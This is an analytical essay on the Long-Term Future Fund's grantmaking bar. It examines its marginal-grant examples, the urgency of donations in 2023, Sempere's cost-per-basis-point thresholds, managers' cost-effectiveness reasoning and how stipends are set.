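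Parikh's budget figures imply that raising the bar from 2.0 to 2.5 would cut six months of spending by a third, from $7.5 million to $5 million. This is a share of dollars rather than grants, and it comes from later applications, but it's close enough to 28% to make Bergal's figure believable.

Open Philanthropy seems to have become even stricter. A commenter on Linch and calebp's appeal noted that about half of Open Philanthropy's earlier grants for the long-term future did not meet its new bar.

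In 2023, the LTFF put roughly the bottom 40% of its above-bar grants on hold, which in effect raised the bar again. Bergal expected to make several of these grants after the fundraising. EA Funds reported that by mid-September the LTFF could afford about $550,000 a month. Over six months, this would pay for every project that a $1 million budget would cover, and about half of the additional projects that a $5 million budget would cover.

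Moving the threshold matters a lot to applicants near it, but the projects just above and just below it may be almost equally good. The fund said in November 2023 that it saw no sharp drop in quality at its threshold, though there had been one in the past.

### Was a dollar worth 40% more in August 2023?

When a reader commenting on the appeal by Linch and calebp asked how urgently the fund needed money, Parikh guessed that $100 then was about as useful as $140 in three months, or $350 in six months, after Open Philanthropy's matching ended. Daniel Eth, another fund manager, restated the first figure, writing that by "Caleb's math" marginal grants were about 40% more valuable per dollar than those Parikh expected to make a few months later.

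No published calculation supported this. Parikh had called the numbers "mostly my gut impression" and warned that they weren't very resilient. It's still possible to check whether they are consistent with each other and with what else the fund knew.

The two figures imply different premiums for money in August. Matching turned a $100 donation into $300 and would still do so in three months, so the $140 figure reflects only the fund's greater need for money in August, a premium of 40%. A donation in six months would not be matched, so Parikh was treating $300 in August as equal to $350 in February, a premium of only 17%. At a 40% premium, the second figure would have been $420. Both figures can be right if the fund expected plenty of money around the end of the year, when many people donate, and less afterward. Parikh did expect donations to rise in December.

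Another check uses a common assumption about diminishing returns. At Zhang's question session, Eth suggested that the value of research spending grows roughly with the logarithm of the total, so every doubling adds the same value. The value of one more dollar is then inversely proportional to total spending. For that dollar to be worth 40% more in August than in November, the fund must be spending about 71% (1/1.4) as much in August as in November.

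The real shortage was larger, because the fund could afford only $550,000 a month in September and its target was $1 million. If the fund expected to reach the target within a few months, the same formula gives a premium of 82%, more than double Parikh's 40%. Oliver Habryka's view also suggests that returns fell quickly. Habryka told EA Funds that the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants of Habryka's time as a grantmaker, but was unsure about the value of funding beyond about $2 million.

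This check is limited because it treats the fund's budget as all the money available. If other funders would have paid for the same projects, the relevant total is much larger, and a shortage at one small fund changes the value of a dollar much less.

A commenter called TylerMaule found the 40% hard to believe, putting it at 160% a year (284% if compounded). TylerMaule argued that at such a rate regular donors should be giving early or taking out loans, and offered to donate to the LTFF at once if it would pass 120% of the amount to EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund in December. On Parikh's figures, the fund would get something worth $1.40 for $1.20. Linchuan Zhang welcomed the offer but wanted to wait a few weeks to see whether donors would fill the gap and whether anyone would offer better terms. This suggests that Zhang, at least, was not relying on the 40% figure, although borrowing against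 donations that might never arrive would also have been risky.

TylerMaule also asked why the fund didn't pay half of each stipend now and decide on the rest in three months, suggesting that it would be better to support 14 researchers this way than 10 with full payment in advance. Zhang replied that grantees with three months of money would spend much of their time looking for jobs, and some would leave for companies or universities. Zhang was not sure the 40% was right either, and had instead been comparing money in hand with money that a donor might give later without having told the fund.

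The funding bar fell after September, so Parikh was right about the direction. By 21 December, donors had used up all of Open Philanthropy's matching money for the LTFF. But the fall can't confirm the 40% figure, because nobody knows how much benefit per dollar a few tenths of a point represents.

### Saving for months but not for years

As a matter of policy, the Long-Term Future Fund didn't normally save money from good years for later ones, although doing so could have kept its bar steadier. It did spread its spending over months, so an unexpectedly large donation in August might also pay for grants in September and October. After a windfall it would look for more applications and lower the bar, and in a lean year it would raise the bar or refer applicants elsewhere. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, tried to make the best grants over decades, and the Patient Philanthropy Fund plans for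 centuries.

The managers did not consider themselves experts on when the field should spend its money, and preferred to let donors decide by choosing when to give. They also thought individuals and large foundations could invest unspent money better, since the fund couldn't take the same risks. Donors had previously objected to funds holding on to their money, and CEA had listed slow payment among its own mistakes.

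These are good reasons for a small fund, but the policy has a drawback. Eth assumed that the good a fund does grows logarithmically with its spending. If a fund spends $12 million one year and $4 million the next, the last dollar spent in the second year then does three times as much good as the last dollar spent in the first. For this reason, Eth thought it generally prudent to spread spending across years, but noted that the LTFF had no plans to do so.

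Donors can do the smoothing themselves only if they know when the fund is short, which was not always obvious. When someone pointed out in 2023 that the fund seemed to have $2 million in the bank, Zhang explained that it had already promised some of this to grantees. By June 2024, Zhang hoped to find institutions and larger individual donors who could give the fund enough money to operate for longer without new donations.

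### A threshold in dollars per unit of risk

Donors could use the fund's bar to compare it with other places to give. In August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund told them to give elsewhere if another organization's marginal dollar did one to three times as much good as its own, with the exact threshold depending on how they valued Open Philanthropy's money. Open Philanthropy was matching each donated dollar with two of its own. If it would otherwise have done *v* times as much good with each of those dollars as the fund, each donated dollar was worth 1 + 2(1 − *v*) dollars to a donor who trusted the fund, or $1.20 if *v* is 0.9 and $2.80 if *v* is 0.1.

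But a donor can't tell from a score of 2.5 whether the marginal grant is worth making. If every application were poor, a fund that ranks them would still spend its budget on the least bad ones. Nuño Sempere proposes a different bar in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, which SoGive commissioned and he posted in July 2026, years after writing it. He measures projects by the dollars spent per basis point of existential risk removed. Existential risk here means the chance of human extinction, and a basis point is 0.01 percentage points, so lowering the risk from 10% to 9.99% removes one.

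Earlier estimates had ranged from $100 million to more than $70 billion per basis point of risk reduced. Zhang estimated $100 million to $1 billion, based on a gut feeling about the pool of grants. Sempere thinks people have often confused what preventing extinction is worth with what a funder should pay for it. Sempere once valued good headphones at $6,000 or more, but paying that much would have been a mistake because excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, a funder should look for the cheapest reductions in risk.

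Sempere suggests three thresholds, each calculated from ranges of guesses:

| Threshold | Median per basis point | Mean per basis point | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum willingness to pay | $4.2M | $5.4M | Fund cheaper projects enthusiastically |
| Technical AI safety research | $26.7M | $94B | Fund cheaper projects |
| Maximum willingness to pay | $3.2B | $6.6B | Reject more expensive projects |

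The minimum assumes that funders concerned with existential risk would gladly spend all their money to eliminate that risk. Sempere guessed that they had $3 billion to $15 billion, and put the risk at 7% to 30% over a period such as the next century. Dividing the midpoint of the money, $9 billion, by the midpoint of the risk, 18.5%, gives about $4.9 million per basis point.

To estimate the maximum, Sempere imagined a project that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. If 30 million people earn $60,000 a year for 16 years, the project costs about $29 trillion, or $2.9 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points. A project that costs more than this per basis point could not solve the problem even with all of humanity's help.

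The middle threshold is the AI safety community's cost so far divided by the risk it has removed. For example, 3,000 people at $100,000 a year for five years cost $1.5 billion. If they lowered the risk by half a percentage point, each basis point cost $30 million. But Sempere's range for the reduction runs from 0.01% to 2%, and his range for the number of people is also wide, so the mean estimate is more than 3,000 times the median. SoGive's editor doubted all four inputs. The calculation also counts only the community's benefits, though Sempere accepts that the community may have increased the risk by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become.

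Sempere had first hoped to use the LTFF as the benchmark, but its marginal grants got worse quickly as it spent more, which made it a "moving target". Its results could also vary a lot from year to year, and its managers spent so little time on each grant that Sempere doubted whether SoGive should defer to them.

Sempere's minimum and middle thresholds also depend on how much money philanthropists have, but the maximum does not. If funders had twice as much money and the risk stayed the same, the minimum would double. The middle threshold would need replacing if a billionaire paid for all the plausible technical research.

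These thresholds are most useful to a donor for screening out very inefficient projects and thinking about large programs. They are much harder to apply to the grants the LTFF made. To meet the minimum threshold of $5.4 million, a $50,000 grant must lower the chance of extinction by about one in a million. The required reduction is about one in five million at a threshold of $26.7 million, and one in 600 million at $3 billion. A fund manager might well learn from interviews and references which of two applicants is the better researcher, but not which of these reductions an applicant would achieve.

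## What the published marginal-grant examples show

The Long-Term Future Fund published three sets of example projects, in August 2023, November 2023 and November 2024, to give donors a more concrete idea of what their money would buy. The 39 projects fall at different distances from the fund's bar for funding. All are fictional, but fund managers based them on real applications. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* concedes that a complete argument for donating would have to look at the fund's marginal grants.

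### How the managers made the examples

For the August set, Caleb Parikh divided a ranked list of recent applications into five groups by how large a budget the fund would need to reach them. Parikh and Linchuan Zhang then picked applications at random from each group, and Zhang altered and merged them into fictional grants that the Long-Term Future Fund considered representative. The random selection matters because the post was part of a fundraising drive, and the managers could otherwise have shown only the applications most likely to impress donors. Merging the applications still involved some judgment, since Zhang had to decide what was representative.

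Each group, or tier, contains only what the fund would add at that budget. With $1.2 million, for example, it would probably pay for everything in the $100,000 and $1 million tiers, and for up to $200,000 of the projects in the $5 million tier.

Parikh and Zhang published ten more examples that November in *Hypothetical grants that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly rejected*. Each drew on one to three real applications from about the previous three months. The managers picked some of the most promising applications they had turned down, rather than sampling at random as before, and warned readers that these were not typical rejections.

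The nine cases in *The Grant Decision Boundary* come from applications that the fund narrowly accepted or rejected over six months in 2024. According to a footnote, all proper nouns are fictional, so readers can't rely on the name given for the university press that is publishing one applicant's book.

A reader of the August post criticized the sampling because it gave every grant the same chance of appearing in the list, regardless of size. Most LTFF grants fell between $2,000 and $169,000 (the 5th and 95th percentiles), so a grant at the top of that range was about 85 times as large as one at the bottom. The reader suggested making a grant's chance proportional to its size, because donors should care about impact per dollar, not per grant.

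The 19 August examples with a total price average about $37,000, close to the $34,600 average for the fund's real grants in the year to March 2023. But the most expensive example costs $120,000, so the examples didn't show donors the largest grants. The sample is also small. The $5 million tier covers $4 million of additional spending, or about 115 grants of average size, but includes only five descriptions.

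### What changes from one tier to the next

The table gives two of the August examples from each tier.

| Budget for six months | Projects the fund might add | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Four-month fellowship for a vital senior contractor at a leading AI safety institution | $40,000 |
| | Three weeks of joint work between an outside expert and a biosecurity team | $4,000 |
| $1M | A year for a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability | $120,000 |
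| | Four months for a physics PhD student to move into AI safety | $7,500 |
| $5M | Nine months for a gifted master's graduate to work with a senior researcher on safety tests | $75,000 |
| | Spanish translation of a blog series, "Most Important Century" | $15,000 |
| $7.5M | A year for a computer science PhD to change research area after an earlier grant produced little | $85,000 |
| | Project management workshop for staff of longtermist organizations | $10,000 |
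| $10M | Master's degree in conflict and security, with a focus on AI and geopolitics | $75,000 |
| | Travel for a PhD student to present an alignment paper | $2,000 |

Price doesn't explain how the examples are ranked. The cheapest of the twenty is the conference trip in the bottom tier, and the most expensive is the interpretability stipend in the second-highest tier. A low price for presenting research doesn't help much if the research itself does little good. The managers didn't think the research behind the conference paper was particularly valuable, even though the paper was going to appear at a prestigious conference.

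Price may matter more between similar applicants. The physics student asked for about $1,900 a month and the computer science PhD for about $7,100. But the PhD had already received money to learn about machine learning safety and had produced no substantial results, so a reader can't tell how much of the gap between the two applicants comes from price and how much from the disappointing record.

Academic credentials don't explain the order either, because every tier includes someone who has a doctorate or is working toward one. Closeness to AI risk also doesn't explain it, because about twelve of the twenty examples directly concern AI safety or governance, including three of the four in the bottom tier.

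A better explanation is that the stronger projects have someone besides the applicant who wants the work done and can judge it. In the top tier, the contractor is already vital to a research institution, and the biosecurity team is ready to work with the visiting expert. The remaining example in that tier is a one-year, $55,000 stipend for a "highly-recommended" theoretical computer scientist to look for new ways advanced models fail. The master's graduate in the $5 million tier has a senior collaborator.

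Further down, the projects are more often training or general support. In one example from the $7.5 million tier, a junior researcher wants $58,000 to hire a communications firm to teach staff at longtermist organizations to communicate better. This training would reduce risk only if several things went right.

The pattern has exceptions. For example, a junior software engineer's request for $40,000 to continue alignment research at a notable institution is in the bottom tier, and nothing in the description except the word "junior" suggests why.

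A reader asked whether three people who each fell short of the bar might clear it by applying as a research group. A fund manager thought this unlikely unless the group offered something more, such as better mentors or evidence that its members kept each other on track.

Scores were most precise near the bar, so some tier boundaries are more reliable than others. For most or all of the six months from which Parikh drew the ranking, the bar was 2.5, which is the boundary between the $5 million and $7.5 million tiers. The tier just above it includes the master's graduate and a legal expert who wants $2,500 for two weeks' work on how antitrust law affects cooperation between AI companies on safety. The tier just below it includes the workshop, the communications firm and the researcher whose earlier grant had produced little. The difference between these two tiers probably reflects real judgments,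 but the difference between the top two tiers may be mostly noise.

Managers and advisers disagreed even about the top tier. According to a footnote, the $4,000 biosecurity visit would have been controversial at a budget of $100,000, because some of them would have funded no biosecurity work with so little money.

### The typical borderline applicant

Zhang also described a common kind of borderline applicant, who is about to finish or has recently finished an undergraduate degree at an Ivy League or comparable university. This person wants a grant for independent research, but the managers don't find the proposal compelling. Sometimes a fairly prominent mentor is excited about the project, but the fund's managers and advisers are not. Other such applicants want to take an introductory course on AI safety, or to spend some months reading about which catastrophic risks are most pressing before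 they choose a career.

The applicant has usually shown some interest, for example by joining a local effective altruism group or a reading group on existential risk. They show signs of above-average but not exceptional ability. Zhang would think better of someone with a longer record in the area, more evidence of dedication or signs of outstanding talent. Deceit or a tendency to take risky actions without consulting others would count against an applicant. So would rumors of misconduct too minor for an investigation by Community Health, a team that handles such concerns in the effective altruism movement.

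Zhang guessed that the median application of this kind would score a little below 2.5 and just above 2.0. By that estimate, the same applicant would have received a grant in the summer of 2022, narrowly missed one in early 2023, and had little chance once the bar reached 2.9.

The good signs in this description are mostly about ability, and degrees, papers and recommendations appear throughout the 39 published examples. The bad signs are mostly about character, but none of the examples mentions deceit or a worrying rumor, so donors can't see how often such a concern decided a close case.

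At Zhang's question session, a reader called porby asked how much extra money in 2028 would be worth as much as one more full-time AI safety researcher starting in 2023. Daniel Eth, another fund manager, used the portrait in his answer. He assumed that a marginal researcher, often someone a bit stronger than the applicant in the portrait, costs about $100,000 a year. At a 10% discount rate, paying that salary forever would take $1 million in 2023 ($100,000 divided by 0.10), which would grow to about $1.6 million after five years at 10%. Eth therefore valued such a person's work at $1 million to $2 million of donations in 2028.

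This calculation shows what the researcher costs. It measures what the work is worth only if the marginal researcher is exactly worth funding, which it doesn't test. Eth acknowledged that a barely fundable person may be worth much less once a funder has paid for them. For many people like the one in the portrait, Eth thought the main benefit was the chance that they would be surprisingly good at alignment research. Readers can't learn much about that chance from a description of the person's first project.

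### Ten applications the fund turned down

In August the managers did not know how much money they would raise, so they had to describe a wide range of budgets. By November they could predict much better what an additional donation would buy. The ten rejected projects in the November set would have cost $467,000 in total, less than the fund had recently been able to spend in a month.

Some of the applicants look stronger than the one in Zhang's portrait. A software engineer with seven years' experience at prominent technology companies asked for $50,000 to spend six months preparing for a technical job in AI safety. The grant would have paid half of the engineer's previous salary, although the fund usually offered about 70%. A former academic with papers in leading journals asked for $25,000 to study how Australia could cope with a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere.

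Other examples fit the description more closely. One person with an undergraduate degree from a top American university and less than three years of work experience asked for $40,000 to spend six months in Washington, talking to more than 50 people in AI governance and applying for jobs.

The descriptions contain little about why the managers said no. One applicant wanted $50,000 for nine months of work that included building lie detectors for language models. The applicant had written two workshop papers, one of which had reached the top three in a competition at a leading machine learning conference. An earlier, smaller LTFF grant had been "fairly successful", but its results were not in the top 5% of the previous year's. That may have been a reason for the rejection, but an odd one, since the fund can't have expected every grant to produce top 5% results.

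The most puzzling case is a $10,000 application from a British fellow at a Washington think tank. The fellow needed an immigration lawyer to help with a green card, which most national security jobs in the US government require, and already had informal job offers from the government. Judging by the description, the grant would cheaply remove one clear obstacle to useful work. Perhaps the managers expected the applicant to find the money anyway, or doubted that the job would make much difference. Someone from the fund acknowledged in the comments that the descriptions leave out what applicants could do without the grant, which could easily decide a case like this one.

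Parikh suggested that donors compare these projects with their next best option, and consider giving more to the LTFF if the projects seemed better or less if they seemed worse. This test is fair but demanding, because a donor has to judge, for instance, whether a year of independent research using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, is worth $130,000. The donor also needs to know what the money would otherwise fund, and Parikh didn't have a good sense of which projects larger organizations were narrowly cutting. Parikh was considering investigating how those organizations would spend additional money, to decide whether the LTFF should keep concentrating on small projects.

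### Two cases from 2024

One 2024 applicant asked for $105,000 for ten months of work on security standards for new machines that make DNA. The project also involved policies for screening DNA orders and getting the industry to agree on them. The applicant had published several papers on the subject and advised manufacturers and government agencies. International consortiums had adopted guidelines the applicant proposed.

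Another applicant asked for $6,000 to spend weekends making language models easier to understand. The applicant planned to write short Python programs that imitate small components of a model, then measure how well the model still predicts text when the programs replace those components. The applicant worked full-time in industry and had published research on language models.

Both projects apparently scored close to the bar, so a record of practical results was not enough to make the DNA project a clear yes. If the managers judged both by benefit per dollar, they must have expected the DNA project to do roughly 17 times as much good, because it cost 17.5 times as much. That ratio would be the same whether both projects were very valuable or nearly worthless.

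Readers cannot learn whether either applicant was funded or why the managers hesitated. A focus on biosecurity may have contributed to their hesitation. At Zhang's 2023 session, Eth said the fund had historically made too many biosecurity grants and focused too little on AI, and that Eth tended to score biosecurity applications lower than colleagues did. Parikh thought the fund should probably still support outstanding biosecurity work. If managers still disagreed about this in 2024, even an excellent biosecurity project could have received a middling average score.

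The description lists plans and past achievements, but it doesn't give the information a donor would need to make an independent estimate: the probability that the industry adopts the standards, how much the grant raises that probability, and how better screening would affect the risk of an attack.

The same is true of the other seven cases, including those with plenty of numbers. A group in Southeast Asia that wanted $50,000 to recruit people into AI safety had grown from 20 active members to more than 250. Participants gave its workshops an 85% satisfaction rating, and 45% of the people it contacted stayed involved. These figures show that the group is active and popular, but not how many members go on to do useful research they would not have done otherwise.

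The 2024 applicants look much stronger than the one in Zhang's portrait, although the bar seems to have been about 2.5 that June, close to where Zhang had placed the earlier applicant. Competition may have increased, so that the same score required a better record. The style of the descriptions could also explain the difference. In the August 2023 set, the managers mentioned some weaknesses, such as an earlier grant without results. The descriptions of the nine 2024 applicants mention almost none, which makes the applicants look stronger.

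### Readers' objections

The 2024 post doesn't identify which projects passed, and one reader "really" missed this information. The introduction describes a mixture of narrow acceptances and rejections, but the closing paragraph describes grants "at or just below" the threshold, so the reader wondered whether the fund had rejected all nine. The reader also asked whether cutting the budgets by 10% to 25% would have been enough to get the projects accepted.

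The missing verdicts matter fairly little to donors, because additional money would go to projects much like these either way. They matter more to applicants, who might have learned what made the difference by comparing a narrowly approved project with a narrowly rejected one.

Other readers worried about discouraging people. After reading the August post, one leaned toward thinking that their own work was not important enough to fund and that they might do better to earn money and donate it. Parikh had the same worry about the list of rejections but decided that openness was worth the risk. A commenter suggested showing grants just above the bar instead. The fund replied that these looked much the same, and the commenter answered that they would still be less discouraging to people near the bar, the group it was most important not to put off. Another reader thought the examples were useful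 to applicants, because some people base major decisions, such as moving to another city, partly on their chances of getting a grant.

The opposite danger is that applicants will copy the examples. Zhang and Parikh advised against tailoring applications to the higher tiers, because a project's success depends heavily on how well it suits the person doing it. When a reader suggested a data science competition to predict which applications would succeed, the fund replied that this would be excessive because it had accepted fewer than a thousand applications in its history. It also feared that applicants would start to optimize their applications for the predictions.

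At Zhang's session, a commenter called Mckiev asked the LTFF to replace the fictional examples with a public database of real applications it would have funded with more money, ideally with their scores. Parikh asked whether identifying details were necessary and offered a fictional sample, a request for £5,000 to £20,000 to run AI safety events in New York. Mckiev wanted real projects that donors could fund directly. Mckiev said that other platforms already collected applications but that evaluating them was hard, and thought a public endorsement from the LTFF would be a strong signal. The fictional examples can help donors decide whether to give to the fund, but donors can't use them to find specific projects to fund themselves.

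### Why the examples are still better than averages

Zhang and Parikh wrote the August post because donors often assume their money will pay for a charity's average work, or even its best. In an invented example, a fund spends its first $1 million on projects that return $5 of benefit per dollar, and could spend another $200,000 on projects that return $1.50 per dollar. If it raises $1.2 million, its average return is about $4.40 per dollar. A donor who relies on that average will expect almost three times as much from the last $200,000 as it achieves. Even a vague description of the projects that the last $200,000 would fund is a better guide than the average.

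Some readers found the August post persuasive for this reason. One had known little about how the fund worked and had been wondering whether to donate elsewhere, but now expected to keep giving. Another regretted that EA Funds would no longer publish all its grants, but thought the examples largely made up for it and became much more likely to recommend the LTFF. These reactions are evidence that donors wanted this kind of information, but they don't show that the marginal grants were good, because the readers knew only what the fund had chosen to describe.

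The examples also went out of date quickly, because the fund's funding bar and the applications it received kept changing. A donor in 2024 could not have assumed that the August 2023 tiers still applied.

In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Nuño Sempere proposes getting firmer evidence about fellowships by comparing people who were barely above the bar with those barely below it, to see whether the first group did better later. The two groups should be similar at the start, so a large difference would suggest that the money had helped. The LTFF's marginal applications would suit this method well, but an outsider would need to know who the applicants were and which of them got the money.

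## How much explicit calculation goes into a decision

Fund managers seem to have approved most grants without writing down an estimate of benefit per dollar. The most direct evidence is an exchange under the Long-Term Future Fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023. A reader asked how often managers made some sort of estimate, such as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. One manager did not have "a great sense of this" but guessed that managers made explicit calculations for 5% to 20% of grants.

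The same manager said that one person often received several similar applications, so repeating a calculation for each might not make sense. A second manager had made calculations for many classes of grant, including independent research, community building and websites, and then mostly applied rules of thumb to individual applications. A third more often compared applications directly with other grants, in many cases implicitly.

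These figures are from memory. The fund paid out 327 grants in that period, so 5% to 20% would mean 16 to 65 calculations. A manager answering at Zhang's question session said the fund had no tool of its own for such work and managers used whatever they liked, which would have made an exact count hard. That manager had recently tried Squiggle, a programming language for calculating with uncertain numbers, and liked it but still found it slow.

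It's also unclear what the 5% to 20% guess includes. A manager might make one careful calculation about stipends and rely on it for thirty applications. Or a manager might put a number on only one part of a decision, as Caleb Parikh did when discounting a workshop grant to the AI company Conjecture. So the guess is decent evidence that few grants got their own calculation, but weak evidence of how much numerical thinking influenced the managers. The scores don't show that influence either, because the Long-Term Future Fund's managers didn't usually try to make them track cost-effectiveness.

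### Comparing an application with a breakeven grant

The third manager had a rough sense of the breakeven grant, an imagined grant exactly worth its cost. If an application cost X times as much as the breakeven grant, the manager asked whether C projects like the application would be better than X × C projects like the breakeven grant. Both options cost the same, and C is used only to avoid fractions of a grant.

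Let V be the expected value of the application and v the expected value of the breakeven grant. The application is the better choice when

C × V > X × C × v

C cancels, which leaves V > X × v. An application that costs X times as much as the breakeven grant must do more than X times as much good.

Suppose someone applies for $90,000 and the breakeven grant costs $30,000. X is 3, so the manager compares the project with three breakeven grants. If the application were for $75,000, X would be 2.5, and the manager could set C to 2 and compare two such projects with five breakeven grants.

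For example, suppose the breakeven grant pays a graduate to try alignment research for a few months, and the manager thinks this has a 4% chance of leading to a useful research career. If both careers would be equally useful, the $90,000 applicant needs a chance of more than 12%. An applicant with a 10% chance would fail the test, despite being 2.5 times as likely as the graduate to have a useful research career.

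The method's great advantage is that the manager does not need to know what a research career is worth. The decision is the same whether the figure is $1 million or $10 million, because it appears on both sides of the comparison. A manager who cannot defend an estimate in dollars per unit of extinction risk might still have good reasons to think one applicant is three times as promising as another.

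This works only when the two projects produce the same kind of benefit. If the $90,000 would pay for work on pandemics, the manager has to form some view of how much that work matters compared with alignment research, and the managers disagreed about this.

The comparison also can't show whether the breakeven grant is worth $30,000. If a manager has overrated short research stipends by a factor of ten, every application that looks slightly better than one will pass. The breakeven grant also has to change with the fund's budget. A manager who was still comparing applications with a borderline case from the summer of 2022 would have approved too many a year later, when the threshold was 0.9 points higher.

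Two managers can also have different breakeven grants in mind. If one thinks $30,000 should buy a 4% chance of a research career and the other thinks 6%, the first will require a 12% chance from the applicant asking for $90,000, and the second will require 18%. If both estimate the applicant's chance at 15%, only the first would fund the grant. Because most applications went to a single investigator and then to the chair for a quick check, the fund might never have noticed such a difference.

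### One calculation for many stipends

The second manager's method avoids some of this by estimating the value of each type of grant once. The public exchange doesn't include such a calculation, but here is a plausible one for a common LTFF grant, a six-month stipend for "upskilling" (learning the skills needed for AI safety work). All the inputs are invented.

- The stipend costs $40,000.
- With the stipend, the recipient has a 15% chance of becoming an AI safety researcher.
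- Without it, the chance is 5%, because some people would find another way in.
- Each additional researcher is worth $600,000 to the field, after subtracting what funders and employers will pay that person over a career.

The stipend raises the chance by 10 percentage points, so its expected value is 10% of $600,000, or $60,000. That is 1.5 times the cost, so the grant is worth making. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

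| Change | Expected value | Value divided by cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60,000 | 1.5 |
| Stipend costs $30,000 | $60,000 | 2.0 |
| Chance with the stipend is 10% | $30,000 | 0.75 |
| Chance without the stipend is 10% | $30,000 | 0.75 |
| Chance without the stipend is zero | $90,000 | 2.25 |
| A researcher is worth $200,000 | $20,000 | 0.5 |
| A researcher is worth $3 million | $300,000 | 7.5 |

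A change of five percentage points in either probability is enough to turn a good grant into a bad one. The ratio varies much more when several inputs change together. With a 10% chance of success and a value of $200,000, the ratio is 0.25. With a 25% chance and a value of $3 million, it is 15, or 60 times as much. The cost affects the ratio least, and it is the only input a manager can take directly from the application form.

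The calculation can still produce a useful rule of thumb. Dividing $40,000 by $600,000 gives 6.7%, so a stipend of this size must raise the applicant's chance of a research career by about 6.7 percentage points. A $20,000 stipend needs to raise it by only about 3.3 points. A manager could then read thirty applications with that standard in mind, without doing a separate calculation for each.

But an average can hide large differences between applicants. Imagine ten people who each want this stipend. For nine of them it would raise the chance of a research career by 5 percentage points, and for the tenth by 55. The average is 10 points, so the class as a whole passes with a ratio of 1.5. Yet each of the nine stipends returns only 0.75 times its cost, while the tenth returns 8.25 times. The class calculation is a good reason to keep reading such applications, but the manager still needs references,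 past work and an interview to identify the tenth person.

One reason to assume that a researcher is worth more than their future pay is that later funders can stop paying for people who turn out not to be very good. At the Long-Term Future Fund's 2020 question session, a manager said that most employers avoid risky hires because firing people harms morale and trial periods take a lot of supervision. A grant lets someone build a portfolio before being hired. The fund also set a higher bar for renewals because it expected some first grants to fail and did not want to pay twice for a failure.

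The fund had little data to replace the invented probabilities. When a reader of the payout report asked what fraction of people with upskilling grants were doing useful work in their area several years later, a manager replied that the fund had nothing public. Some lightweight internal checks suggested that the grants were often useful, and the fund was planning a fuller review, mostly with outside evaluators. Another reader wrote that they and other grantmakers would be "extremely interested" in the answer, which suggests that other funders also lacked this data.

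Even a complete follow-up would let the fund estimate only the probability with the stipend. To estimate the probability without it, the fund would have to know what similar people did when they didn't receive one.

### The value of a researcher

Managers published one calculation of what a person's work is worth. At Zhang's session, Daniel Eth valued a marginal researcher at $1 million in 2023, equivalent to $1.6 million in 2028, assuming a cost of $100,000 a year and a 10% discount rate.

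Eth knew this left a lot out. He said one could in principle give every important uncertainty a probability distribution and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from those distributions. Instead, he made simplifying assumptions and wrote his answer "on the fly". He assumed the field would still have one major donor giving a similar amount, that AI would not have changed the economy in strange ways, and that donors would find opportunities about as good as those in 2023. He also ignored rising wages and the fact that careers end.

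The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Value in 2023 | Equivalent in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0M | $1.6M |
| The researcher works for 15 years, not forever | $0.8M | $1.2M |
| The discount rate is 7% | $1.4M | $2.0M |
| The cost rises by 3% a year | $1.4M | $2.3M |
| The field spends three times as much in 2028 | $1.0M | $4.8M |

One manager at the session gave a median estimate of 15 years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Eth noted in a footnote that AI might force the researcher into retirement. The 7% rate is included because Eth gave 10% as the long-run return on American shares after inflation. The usual estimate is about 7%, and 10% is closer to the return before inflation.

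The first three changes make little difference, since the results stay in or just above Eth's range of $1 million to $2 million. The change in the last row matters more because, if returns are logarithmic as Eth assumes, tripling spending also triples the number of dollars needed to match the researcher. Funding has grown quickly since 2023, and Manifund expects several large funders to at least double their giving in 2026. Eth had warned that new billionaire donors could make money much less valuable by 2028.

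Lauro Langosco, a guest fund manager, answered the same question without a calculation. Langosco's "wild guess" was a 90% interval from $500,000 to $10 million, partly because the answer depends so much on the researcher. The top of this interval is 20 times the bottom, while the highest 2028 value in the table is four times the lowest.

Eth also guessed that a decent number of researchers would be worth ten times as much as the marginal one, and that a few might be worth a hundred times as much. Ten times his estimate for the marginal researcher is $10 million to $20 million, while Langosco's interval ends at $10 million. Eth seems to have expected many more researchers to be worth over $10 million than Langosco did, though the two managers may have had different people in mind.

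A few exceptionally valuable researchers could account for most of the value of a fund's stipends. If one researcher in a hundred is worth a hundred times as much as each of the others, that researcher contributes slightly more than the other 99 combined. A manager's estimate for the whole group therefore depends heavily on whether such researchers are one in a hundred or one in two hundred, and hardly at all on the discount rate.

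Using Eth's $1 million as the value of a new researcher in the upskilling calculation would be a mistake, because the figure is a cost. A stipend that produced a researcher worth exactly that much would have been wasted. Eth thought this rarely mattered in practice because very few people are almost exactly at the point of indifference, but the whole benefit of a stipend is the amount by which someone exceeds that point.

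### Why pay was easier to calculate

The managers were more systematic about how much to pay. In an appendix to the Long-Term Future Fund's payout report, Parikh described a procedure that managers commonly followed once they had decided that an applicant was worth funding:

1. Estimate what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they plan to work.
2. Compare the amount they asked for with 70% of that salary.
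3. If the two are close, pay what the applicant asked for.
4. If they are far apart, consider a change, taking into account things like the applicant's track record.

Managers were more willing to cut a request that seemed too high than to raise one that seemed too low. The fund's chair and Parikh, as director of EA Funds, then reviewed the amount.

For example, someone who could earn $150,000 a year in industry might ask for $75,000 to cover six months. The rule suggests $52,500, so the manager would consider a cut. If the same person had asked for $40,000, they would probably have received $40,000.

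Oliver Habryka wrote in his explanation of a $220,000 grant to the alignment researcher Alex Turner for a year's work that he wanted a fairly objective standard for stipends. Applicants could work it out for themselves, which would save both sides a lot of negotiation. He thought that stipends that were too low would lead many of the best people to go into industry, and that stipends that were too high would attract people who hoped to be paid well for unsupervised work with little to show for it.

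Habryka also thought that self-employed people should generally get 20% to 40% more, because they pay for health insurance, administration and some taxes that an employer would otherwise cover. This increase would raise a stipend of 70% of the industry salary to between 84% and 98%. Without it, the stipend is equivalent to only about 50% to 58% of the industry salary after paying those costs. Turner's $220,000 implies an industry salary of about $314,000 if Habryka applied only the 30% discount, or between $224,000 and $262,000 if Habryka also applied the increase for self-employment.

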